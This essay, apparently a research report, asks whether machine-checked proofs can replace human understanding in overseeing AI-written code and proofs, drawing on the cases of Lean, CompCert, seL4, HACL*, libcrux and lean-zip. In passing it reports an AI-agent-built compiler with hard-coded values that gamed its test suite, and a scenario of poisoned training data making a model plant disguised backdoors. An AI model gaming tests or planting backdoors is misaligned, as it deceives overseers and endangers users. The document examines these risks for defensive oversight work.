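# Can machine-checked correctness replace human understanding in overseeing AI-produced work?

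## What does a machine check prove, and what does an overseer need to know?

Formal verification uses machine-checked logic to prove that a program or design meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement covers. Unlike testing, which runs a program on only some inputs, a proof also covers the ones nobody thought to try. People write these proofs in a proof assistant, software that provides a formal language for proofs and checks them. Mathematicians use the same software to check theorems. The best known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle.

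For decades, writing machine-checked proofs was specialist work, because spelling out a proof in full detail usually took far more labour than writing the program or the ordinary mathematical argument. AI has removed much of that labour. In August 2026 dozens of agents running the AI model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines of Lean. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system. The core of xv6 is 6,657 lines of code, and the proof is about 1.6 million lines. They count it as a benefit that they did not have to inspect the proof, since Rocq checks it. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) describes the output of such projects as too large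 for any one person to read, understand and check without a substantial collective effort.

Distinguishing four things helps establish what someone who has not read the work knows about it once the check has passed: what people want; the specification, a formal statement of what a program must do or what a theorem asserts; the artifact, which is the program or theorem itself; and the proof that the artifact meets the specification.

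People want the xv6 operating system to work. Its specification is much narrower. If the user types `echo hello world` at the console, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, and similar clauses cover some other commands. The artifact is the compiled system. In mathematics the artifact and the specification are more similar, since a theorem is little more than its statement, but a mathematician can still intend one result and write down another. In both fields the computer handles only the specification, the artifact and the proof, so it can't check whether the specification matches what people want.

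### From a proof to steps a kernel can check

A person or an AI usually writes a proof as a series of tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify both sides". Tactics are programs, some of them elaborate, that produce a proof term, which is the whole argument written out in a small formal language with no step missing. The kernel, the part of the proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid, then checks that term. According to Lean's manual, its kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel would reject the bad proof term. Rocq has the same design, known as the de Bruijn criterion, in which one need only trust the small program that checks the proof, however someone found it.

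The check treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as a value of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Composing it with a function from Q to R gives a proof of "P implies R". LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* shows this example beside the same function in an ordinary programming language. To check a theorem, the kernel works out the type of the proof term from its parts and compares it with the statement the author declared, unfolding definitions where necessary. If the two match, the kernel accepts the theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, describes this comparison as the real test of a proof.

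Checking a proof is easier than finding one because the checker has the whole argument and only has to confirm that each step follows by a rule. Someone searching for a proof has to choose the steps, and most choices don't lead to a proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof.

Checking the Fermat proof took much less time than finding it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a clean build, which includes rerunning the tactics, takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores. The search took eleven days and about six billion tokens of model output, with a published human proof to follow. The agents also made mistakes. On the last day, for example, one passed a lemma as true and another found a counterexample. Such mistakes waste time but do not corrupt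 the result, because a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false lemma. This is why the arrangement suits language models so well. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) says a model can act as "a tireless, fallible generator of candidates" for a checker that contains no AI.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies that for every input, the output must be in increasing order, with repeated numbers allowed. In Lean's library, a list is in order if, for every pair of elements, the earlier one is no larger than the later one. An empty list has no pairs, so it meets this condition trivially, and the library includes this fact as `List.Pairwise.nil`.

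Now take a program that ignores its input and returns the empty list. The program and its complete proof fit in a few lines:

```lean
def lazySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_ordered :
    ∀ xs, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (lazySort xs) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The last line is the proof term. Its type is "for any list, the empty list is in order". The declared statement is "for any list `xs`, `lazySort xs` is in order". The kernel unfolds the definition of `lazySort`, gets the empty list, finds that the type and the statement agree, and accepts the theorem. The theorem is true but useless to anyone who wanted a list sorted. In a specification error like this one, the specification differs from what people meant, so a valid proof establishes the wrong thing.

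The example is common. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same program, and *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington lecture slide, has a variant that overwrites an array with the numbers from 1 to *n*. The obvious fix, requiring the output to have the same length as the input, does not rule out this variant, because the numbers from 1 to *n* are in order and have the right length whatever the input was. LambdaClass gives the same-length condition as another example of a weak specification for sorting.

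The condition that is really missing is that the output contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. The counting matters, since otherwise a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language Lisp, wrote the condition out in a draft called *Stating the Correctness of LISP Programs* (1978). Put together with the condition on order, and writing count(*x*, *u*) for the number of times *x* occurs in the list *u*, it comes to this:

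$$\forall u.\; \mathrm{ordered}(\mathrm{sort}(u)) \;\wedge\; \forall x.\; \mathrm{count}(x, \mathrm{sort}(u)) = \mathrm{count}(x, u)$$

The lazy program fails on the list containing only 1, because 1 occurs once in the input and not at all in the output. It does not meet the specification, so there is no proof for a sound kernel to accept. The program that writes 1 to *n* fails on the list containing only 5.

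A real sorting program passes, but its proof now takes some work. *Specifications in Practice*, a course text, gives the proof for insertion sort, which inserts each element in turn into its place in a sorted list. The proof first shows that a single insertion leaves the list in order and adds the new element without losing any others. Induction on the length of the list then extends both facts to the whole program.

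For lists of numbers, the stronger specification fixes the output completely, because a given collection of numbers has only one increasing order. This is about the strongest form of functional correctness, the property that a program gives the specified output for each input. But if the task changes slightly, to sorting customer records by surname, the specification no longer fixes the output completely. Two customers called Jones can come out in either order, and a user who wants them to keep their original order has to specify that separately.

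The machine check did not reveal the gap in the weaker specification; a person had to notice it. *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on verifying this same program, says that one cannot prove that a specification is the right one, because the requirement is an informal idea in somebody's mind. The chapter suggests stating the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent, for instance by comparing only neighbouring elements in one version and all pairs in the other. This protects well against a slip in a definition, but it would not have caught this error, because both versions concern only order and the empty list satisfies both. McCarthy had already observed that an English specification may also fail to express what its writer "really meant". Formalising the English adds a second translation that can go wrong.

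A research system has the same kind of gap. The theorem about xv6 lists the legal outputs but does not require the system to produce any, so a machine that never printed anything would not violate the limits on console output. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out and answer that one can run xv6 in an emulator and watch it print. This is sensible and shows that the theorem is not empty, but it is a test, so it covers only the inputs that somebody tries.

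### What a passing check licenses

Stated exactly, a successful check licenses one conditional claim:

> If the trusted base works, this artifact meets this specification.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that no proof covers. For a theorem in Lean, it includes the soundness of the logic, the kernel, and the computer that runs the kernel. For a program that people run, *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds the Lean compiler, which translates the program into C, and the C compiler, which turns that into machine code. A proof about the source code holds for the running program only if both compilers preserve the code's behaviour.

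The verification boundary separates the code that proofs cover from the code that people trust without proof, and whoever runs the project decides where to draw it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich drew theirs very low, proving their theorem about the bytes of the compiled system, so an error in the C compiler cannot undermine it. They still have to trust Rocq's checker and a formal model of the processor, the memory and the attached devices, and such a model can be wrong. Along with 11 bugs in xv6, they found one in the processor model, which they had taken ready-made from the organisation that maintains the RISC-V processor standard.

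The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator, which reduces how much an overseer has to trust. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, in a trusted environment. The tool then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, that it uses only permitted axioms, and, in the strictest mode, that several independently written kernels all accept it. The precaution is reasonable because Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug that let Lean mark a bogus proof as checked.

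Even this procedure relies on some assumptions. Most are technical, such as the absence of a bug that all the kernels share, but one is that the person who wrote the statement made no mistake in it. The Lean Language Reference accordingly separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Running more kernels helps only with the first question, by making a wrong answer less likely.

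### What an overseer wants

An overseer, here, is whoever has to decide whether to accept a piece of work, put it to use and keep it in use. Conformity to a specification is part of what that person wants, but the full list is longer:

1. The work contains no errors against its specification. A passing check delivers this, as far as the trusted base holds.
2. The specification is the right one. *ProofStudio* (2026) gives the usual terms: verification establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, while validation asks whether the statement captures the requirement. The lazy sorting program passes verification and fails validation.
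3. The work does nothing harmful that the specification leaves out. A sorting program that also sent a copy of every list to a stranger would still return the right output. The xv6 theorem, similarly, does not rule out one process leaking data to another.
4. People can extend the work and repair it. When Lean moved from version 4.30 to 4.33, along with its mathematical library, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files behind the Fermat theorem needed individual repair.
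5. Someone knows why the work is correct. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns of "odorless" proofs, which may pass every formal check and yet give little insight into the mathematics around the theorem.
6. Someone can answer for the work. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that a colleague who signs off on a change can face questions and sanctions afterwards, whereas an AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding organisation arranges it.

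Assuming that everything after the first item requires human understanding would settle the question by definition. Here, understanding an artifact means being able to explain it, predict its behaviour and change it. Someone who understands insertion sort can explain why the output is in order, predict that the running time will grow with roughly the square of the length on a badly ordered list, and make the program sort in descending order by reversing one comparison and adjusting the proof to match. Understanding is a matter of degree. Dykstra notes that large software systems have long exceeded any single person's comprehension, so complete understanding is not a fair standard for AI-produced work either.

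A person can also have some of the three abilities without the others. Someone who has never opened the sorting program, but has read its full specification and trusts the check, can predict the output for any list of numbers. Many people could not do that after reading the code. But the person who read only the specification cannot predict how long the program will take, because the specification covers only the result, and could not explain why the program works. To change the program, they could write down correctly what the new version has to do, ask an AI for it, and run the check again.

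## Why might no one need to read verified code?

Hardly anyone reads the machine code a compiler makes from a program. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expects people to treat AI-written source code the same way. A developer would state the properties a program must have, an AI would write the program and a proof that it has them, and nobody would look at the code.

Kleppmann's argument is mostly about how much work proofs take. seL4, the verified core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of program. When verification takes that much work, most software developers are better off putting up with the bugs. Kleppmann expected language models to reduce the work, since the proof checker catches their mistakes.

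Much of this has already happened. The AI-written proof about xv6 has roughly 240 lines for each line of the core system, ten times the ratio for seL4. This suggests that the length of a proof matters much less once no person has to write or read it. The ratio is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because the two projects proved different things with different tools.

The plan also needs a checker that people can trust, and Kleppmann points out that checkers are small and can have proofs of their own. Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, told Lorica in October 2026 that two of Lean's checkers now have such proofs (*When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, 2026). Kleppmann still expects software to have bugs. He thinks the hard part will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about, but he counts this as progress because a specification is much easier to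 write than a proof.

### What reviewers miss

The case for relying on easily produced proofs instead of reading code is stronger if reading works poorly, and De Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that it does. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of people. AI makes this problem worse because people stop reading code carefully when it is good enough most of the time, and there is far more of it to read.

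Deliberate flaws are harder still to find. De Moura points out that someone who poisons a model's training data could make it plant vulnerabilities in the code it writes, and could study the test suite to make sure no test exposes them. For example, a login routine might accept the correct password and also one particular string of 40 characters. Random testing will practically never try that string, and a competent attacker will disguise the comparison so that a reader misses it. But if the specification requires the routine to accept a password only when it matches the stored one, no valid proof exists, however good the disguise, because the secret string violates that requirement.

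Checking code against a specification can replace reading it because the specification defines "correct" independently of the AI that wrote the code. Tests offer less protection, particularly when they rest on the same wrong assumptions as the code or when the AI can write code just to pass them. De Moura describes a 100,000-line C compiler, written by a team of AI agents in two weeks, that contained hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. He concludes that a proof cannot be gamed.

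That is right about the proof, but a program can still satisfy a weak specification without doing what was intended, as the sorting program that returns an empty list does. The protection is only as good as the specification, and it is weaker if the same AI helped write the specification. De Moura wants the checker to come from someone other than the AI's vendor, and the same reasoning applies at least as strongly to the specification.

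### Checking the question

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026), a Stanford blog post, applies the idea to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too extensive for people to check or too difficult for them to follow. Miranda has the verifier check the answer, leaving the human to check the question.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. The statement takes about one line of Lean, and the proof takes 13 million lines. Someone who knows school algebra and a little of Lean's notation can confirm that the one line states the theorem correctly, without knowing how the proof works.

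Miranda thinks a person still has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, though these are much smaller than the proof. Miranda also considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof at all.

How much smaller depends on the subject. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem takes only whole numbers, addition and powers, which most people understand and whose definitions Lean's users have relied on for years. A theorem about a compiled C program may also fit in a few lines, but its definitions have to describe the C language and a processor. To know exactly what the theorem means, a reader has to know what those descriptions contain or trust someone who does.

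### Proof-carrying code

The arrangement is older than language models. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed it for operating systems that have to run code from strangers, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) developed it in more detail. The sender attaches a proof that the program is safe, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. A digital signature can establish who sent a program, but even trusted senders make mistakes.

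The receiver first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only the memory it is allowed to read. The sender compiles the program, finds a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both. The receiver works out from the machine code which formula must be true for the program to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes it. If it does, the program can run at full speed with no further checks.

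To get the formula, the receiver works backwards through the instructions. Take an instruction that loads a value from memory into a register $r_d$, where the address is $n$ places after the one held in another register, $r_s$. In slightly simplified notation, the condition for instruction $i$ is

$$VC_i \;=\; \mathrm{readable}(r_s + n)\;\wedge\; VC_{i+1}\,[\,r_d := \mathrm{mem}(r_s + n)\,]$$

For a load instruction, the address must be readable, and the next instruction's requirements must hold once $r_d$ contains the loaded value. Other instructions have similar rules. Loops also need a hint, a fact that stays true on every pass. Necula says finding these hints is the main difficulty in general.

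Necula's example is a hand-optimised function that adds up the numbers in a list. Just before reading the first element, the function tests that the list is not empty, since the read would otherwise be unsafe. If someone deletes the test in transit, the receiver computes a different formula, and the enclosed proof no longer matches it. A new proof would not help, because the altered program is unsafe.

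Necula claims that any tampering is either detected or harmless, where "harmless" means only that the program still obeys the policy. Somebody could make the function return the wrong total and supply a valid proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver would accept it because the policy covers only memory and doesn't check the arithmetic.

The receiver never reads the program and does not need to trust whoever wrote it. In Necula's trials with network traffic filters, hand-written machine code with proofs attached ran ten times faster than equivalent filters written in an interpreted language, and checking the proofs took negligible time. The weak point was on the sender's side, where Necula used a very simple theorem prover and doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size. AI has changed the sender's side most, and the receiver does not have to trust the AI any more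 than it trusted the original sender.

Using the same policy for every program makes the receiver's job much easier. Memory safety means the same thing for a network filter as for a function that adds up a list, so experts can write the policy once, with great care. Kleppmann, however, wants proofs that each program does what its own users need, and those needs differ from program to program.

### CompCert's theorem

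People stopped reading machine code even though no one had proved their compilers correct. They trust ordinary compilers because many other people have used them. In everyday software, according to CompCert's manual, the bugs a compiler adds are also negligible compared with those already in the source program. People did read the machine code where a mistake could be disastrous. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), reports that makers of safety-critical software turned off all of the compiler's optimisations and reviewed its output by hand.

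Leroy led the development of CompCert to give them something better. It is a verified compiler, meaning one with a proof that it keeps a program's behaviour when translating it to machine code. It accepts nearly all of the C language. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, gives the theorem as it stands in Rocq, and in ordinary notation it is

$$\mathrm{Comp}(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C)\;\wedge\; S\ \text{safe}\;\Longrightarrow\;\forall B.\;\bigl(C \Downarrow B \;\Rightarrow\; S \Downarrow B\bigr)$$

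Here $S$ is the source program, $C$ is the compiled program, and $S \Downarrow B$ means $S$ can run with the observable behaviour $B$. A behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs in order, and whether it finishes, runs for ever or goes wrong. So if CompCert successfully compiles a safe program, the compiled program can behave only in ways the source program allows.

The inner arrow points only one way because C leaves some choices to the compiler. If an expression calls two functions, one printing A and the other B, the source program allows both AB and BA, but the compiled program may always print AB.

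"Safe" means that the source program cannot go wrong, for instance by reading past the end of an array. The C standard does not define what happens then, so the compiler has no correct behaviour to preserve, and the theorem gives no guarantee for such programs.

The theorem also applies only when compilation succeeds. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, much as the lazy sorting program satisfied its specification. This gap does little harm because users find out at once that their program will not compile, and Leroy leaves it to ordinary testing.

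The great advantage of CompCert's theorem is that it extends proofs about a source program to the compiled program. If someone has proved that a source program is safe and that all its behaviours meet some requirement, the compiled program meets it too, because the theorem shows that any behaviour of the compiled program is also a behaviour of the source program. Leroy did not need to know the requirement in advance, and it can concern any observable behaviour, but not running time or memory use. Those can matter a good deal for code that handles secrets. By 2011 the development had taken four person-years and 50,000 lines of Rocq, but users can apply the theorem to a new program without writing any more proof about the compiler.

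### What random testing found

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared a number that summarised the final values of the program's variables. If the number from one compiler differed from the rest, that compiler had probably compiled the program incorrectly.

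This works only if each program has exactly one correct result, since otherwise two correct compilers could produce different results. Csmith's programs must therefore avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard of the time, and their results must not depend on any of the 52 kinds of choice the standard leaves open. Much of the tool's complexity comes from this requirement.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a comparison incorrectly, so that 1 counted as greater than 255. The team spent most of its effort on GCC and LLVM, whose developers responded to its reports, so the bug counts can't be used to rank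 the compilers.

CompCert had bugs too. Six of the bugs that produced wrong code were in its unverified front end, which turned a program's text into the form where the proofs began. For example, CompCert got the wrong answer when comparing −1 with the result of a logical "and". Two other bugs generated PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for the space available. The proofs had not ruled this out because CompCert's formal model of the processor omitted the size limit. The assembler, which turns the instructions into binary, caught the mistake. The processor model for xv6 also had a bug.

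Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimisations, though they found some in those of every other compiler they tested. They ran their testing tool, Csmith, on the version then under development for about six years of processor time without finding any case where the compiler produced wrong code.

Csmith did not generate programs with strings, floating-point numbers or dynamic memory, so this clean result covers only part of C. The comparison is still strong, because the same tool, with the same restrictions, found bugs in all the other compilers. Later experience is also consistent with the result. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the places where CompCert could still go wrong and reports that none of the known problems were in the verified parts. Most were in the code that expands and prints assembly instructions,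 at the very end of compilation. The causes were mundane, such as the tedium of getting every instruction's operands in the right order, and the paper recommends systematic testing.

This is good evidence for Kleppmann's argument. For the verified parts of CompCert, proof has worked better than the review and testing that other compilers received. The evidence also suggests that people should still check the code outside the verification boundary and the models of the language and the hardware.

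### How far the analogy goes

The nuclear industry already has something close to what Kleppmann describes. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the French company Framatome builds software that shuts down reactors. Engineers draw a diagram of standard blocks joined by signals. One program turns the diagram into C, a second program that shares no code with the first confirms that the C matches the diagram, and CompCert produces the machine code. Everything after the diagram is automatic, and the process does not permit anyone to intervene. Because the translation is checked, engineers can run their analyses and simulations on the diagram and rely on the results.

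Even so, Berard and Kreckel do not expect this to replace validation of the complete system. If the diagram is wrong, a faithful translation of it will be wrong too.

Framatome's checks and CompCert's theorem work so well in large part because they all concern a fixed kind of translation. Morrisett (2009), in *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with Leroy's article, observes that compilers have a fairly clean notion of correctness and that most software does not. For a web browser, Morrisett thinks people can at best formalise some safety and security properties, and will have to revise these almost as often as the code when they learn more about failures and attacks.

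The specification of a newly written program also lacks the scrutiny that CompCert's has had, and may have had only one reader. Every program compiled with CompCert relies on the same descriptions of C and of the processor, so each error found in them gets fixed for everyone. Even with that scrutiny, the PowerPC model was missing a size limit.

A more basic weakness of the analogy is that programmers who ignore the machine code can still read the source. The source determines nearly everything the program observably does, and CompCert's theorem uses it as the specification. A separate specification usually determines much less, like the one that the lazy sorting program satisfied. Someone who reads neither the source nor the machine code can find out which of the allowed behaviours the program has only by running it.

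De Moura's answer, which works well for some programs, is to use an inefficient but obviously correct program as the specification. The AI then writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent. For sorting, the simple program could repeatedly take the smallest number left in the list. It is only a few lines long, yet it defines the correct output for every input, however complicated the fast version is. This restores the analogy, with the simple program as the source code and the fast one as the machine code. Someone still has to read the simple program, but it is much shorter than the fast one. A project to convert the zlib compression library to Lean uses this approach.

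No such short program exists for a web browser, so a proof about one would have to be limited to properties of the kind that Morrisett mentions. Morrisett still expected machine-checked proofs to replace human audits in certifying safety-critical or security-critical software. That seems reasonable for those properties, but it is much less than Kleppmann promises, since a browser could be proved memory-safe and still display every page wrongly.

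## How has verified software held up in use?

Csmith's tests of CompCert found bugs in the code and models that the proofs assumed were correct, but none in the verified optimisations. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reported 16 bugs in three other verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which runs a service across several computers. Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers and others gave clients wrong results, but none were in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

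Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. These were research prototypes, so the count is a poor guide to how many faults mature software has, though the breakdown is more useful for deciding where to look. The team wrote a tool to test the boundaries of what the proofs cover, and it could find 13 of the bugs automatically.

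seL4, the verified operating-system core, has a longer list of theorems than any of these. Besides functional correctness, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists three results. The compiled binary behaves as the proofs about the source code require, so the C compiler is no longer in the trusted base. The system enforces its access rules, so a program cannot touch memory it has no permission to use. And where those rules separate two programs, nothing that one does affects what the other can observe, though this last theorem leaves out timing.

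The seL4 proofs assume that the processor behaves as its model describes, and that the start-up code, a small amount of hand-written assembly and the code that manages the processor's caches are correct. They also assume that no device writes directly over seL4's own memory. Some theorems hold only for certain types of processor and certain settings. The proofs do not cover device drivers, which run outside seL4 as ordinary programs, so a faulty disk driver could lose a file without contradicting any theorem. The seL4 project publishes these assumptions, so a prospective user can check them against a particular machine.

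### Nine years of HACL*

HACL* is a verified library of cryptographic algorithms that Firefox and Linux have adopted. Its developers write the algorithms in F*, a language that relies on an automatic solver for most proof work, and a tool called KaRaMeL then translates the result into C. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes how the library has fared since 2017. Bhargavan has worked on the library throughout, so this is an insider's account, though a fairly candid one.

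The project has 245,000 lines of verified F*, which produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Twice in nine years, the developers found an error in the specification of verified code and had to change the code and the proofs.

More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs that come with the generated code. A typical bug involved endianness, the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number, and appeared when someone tried the library on a type of machine that the project's tests did not cover. Bhargavan gives no total, but if the stubs had more bugs than the verified code, which is 75 times as long, they had more than 75 times as many bugs per line.

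Part of that difference arises because the stubs deal with the quirks of particular machines, where mistakes are easy to make. A proof about the algorithm would not have helped, but running the tests on more machines would have.

### The libcrux dispute

Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also maintains libcrux, a younger cryptographic library written in Rust. It reuses code from HACL* and adds new implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Cryspen has verified many of the core modules but not the whole library, which is still in pre-release.

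In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on different computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces the fault to a substitute routine for processors that lack a certain instruction. The routine passed the wrong arguments, which corrupted a hash function that much of the library relies on. The routine was unverified, and Bhargavan, who wrote it, says the test machines never ran it.

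In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs. Eleven of them were new. The paper places nine of the thirteen in unverified code and four in verified specification or proof code.

The nine bugs caused the practical problems. One, another endianness bug, made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some messages. Another was in hpke-rs, which numbers each message it encrypts and must never use a number twice with the same key. Its counter had only 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages it would have returned to zero without warning, and the repeated numbers could have let an attacker read messages. In a third, a verified decryption function correctly returned an error when someone had tampered with a message, but the unverified code around it responded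 by crashing the program, even though the correct error handling was on the next line, commented out.

A fault in signature checking shows how misleading the label "verified" can be for a whole library. An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers, $z$, and the standard tells the verifier to reject the signature if any of them is as large as $\gamma_1 - \beta$ in absolute value, where $\gamma_1$ and $\beta$ are fixed constants. The programmer had doubled the first constant, so libcrux compared the numbers with $2\gamma_1 - \beta$ instead. But the encoding of a signature cannot hold a number larger than $\gamma_1$, and

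$$\max_i |z_i| \;\le\; \gamma_1 \;<\; 2\gamma_1 - \beta$$

so the test could never reject anything. In the smallest version of ML-DSA the limit should have been 130,994. The code used 262,066, and the largest number a signature can contain is 131,072. A dishonest signer could therefore make signatures that libcrux accepted and other software refused. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) points out that Cryspen had marked 27 modules for verification, mostly arithmetic and encoding, but not the top-level code that decides whether a signature is valid. Cryspen fixed the bug in March 2026.

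### Were there bugs in the verified code?

On 12 February 2026, when Kobeissi had published only the first few findings, Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, replied with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which describes three errors in the material on ML-KEM.

The first is a wrong constant. ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3,328 to $d$ bits and later expands them again. To expand a shortened number $y$, the standard multiplies it by $3329/2^d$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. With whole-number division, that means adding half the divisor first:

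$$\mathrm{Decompress}_d(y) \;=\; \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

The specification in F* added 1,664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. Adding 1,664 is correct when shortening a number, where the divisor is 3,329, and someone had evidently copied the constant from there. With $d = 1$ and $y = 0$, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software writes that the specification's formula and the correct one disagree on every input for the values of $d$ that ML-KEM uses. That is slightly exaggerated, since both give 0 for $d = 11$ and $y = 0$, but they disagree often enough to make the specification useless.

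The second error was in the encryption specification, which added two polynomials in different representations without first converting one of them. The third was a lemma claiming that every result of a function that extracts 12-bit numbers fits in one bit.

In the first two cases, the Rust code that users run was correct and only the specification was wrong. The specification demanded different results from those the code produced, so a sound checker would have rejected any proof that the code met it. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to argue that finished proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The false lemma would also have failed, so running the checks in full should have revealed all three errors.

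The verification language F* lets developers "admit" a module, which means accepting its claims without proof. The build for Cryspen's cryptographic library, libcrux, did this by default for modules that were slow to check and for the main encryption module. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no setting that ever switched the slow checks on, although Cryspen's documentation listed the modules as verified. Cryspen's Bhargavan wrote that all the code must be reverified before the company accepts any proposed change. That is hard to reconcile with Symbolic Software's account of these modules, which the build files support.

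The fourth error, which Symbolic Software published a week later, was in the formal description of some processor instructions that ML-DSA uses. A function meant to multiply $x$ by $y$ multiplied $x$ by itself. The processor multiplies correctly, so again the running code was fine. A setting hid the faulty definition from the solver, so the proofs relied on a set of unproved axioms, which described multiplication correctly.

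Symbolic Software's conclusion that the solver would accept incorrect code as correct seems too strong. The definition and the axioms contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, but the solver never saw the definition, and the axioms alone are true of ordinary multiplication. The contradiction is still a problem, because if someone later changed the setting, it could make false claims provable without any warning from the build.

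So Bhargavan's statement holds if "code" means the code that runs, since none of the four errors changed what users computed. But it was much less reassuring than it sounded, because some modules documented as checked had not been. An overseer who relies on checking instead of reading has to know that the check ran, which modules it covered, and which claims were taken on trust. Somebody has to look at the build files to find this out, but they don't need to understand the cryptography.

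Cryspen has since changed some of its practices. Its security notice *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) credits Kobeissi with reporting two of the bugs it covers, and the company has promised a notice for every release that fixes bugs. Cryspen had not issued one for the wrong keys and signatures of 2025, and an outside developer eventually did.

### Amazon's library

Kobeissi also examined the verified parts of AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, and found the same types of failure there. In dealing with these failures, Amazon was more consistent than Cryspen about documenting what its proofs covered and running the proofs automatically.

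According to slides from AWS (2024), no change goes into AWS-LC until all the proofs pass, and a full run takes about 30 minutes. The speed matters because libcrux's build skipped some proofs that were slow. AWS-LC's proofs also cover the kind of code that caused problems in libcrux. Kostic (2026), in *AWS-LC deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale*, describes an ML-KEM implementation with guarantees for both the C code and the processor-specific assembly. In libcrux, the equivalent processor-specific routines were assumed correct without proof.

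This evidence comes from Amazon's own engineers and a critic of Cryspen, so the ranking deserves little weight. The practices are easy to copy, and outsiders can check whether a project follows them.

### lean-zip

People wrote the code in all of these systems. AI agents wrote lean-zip, the Lean version of the zlib compression library, and they wrote its proofs too. Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization ran the project with Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training in theorem proving, and gave it very little guidance. De Moura describes the steps in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. The AI first wrote a readable implementation, which passed zlib's existing tests. Then it stated and proved the important properties, and after that it began work on a faster version. In ordinary notation, with $d$ for the data, $|d|$ for its size in bytes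 and $\ell$ for the compression level, the main theorem is

$$\forall d, \ell.\;\; |d| < 2^{30} \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d, \ell)) = \mathrm{ok}(d)$$

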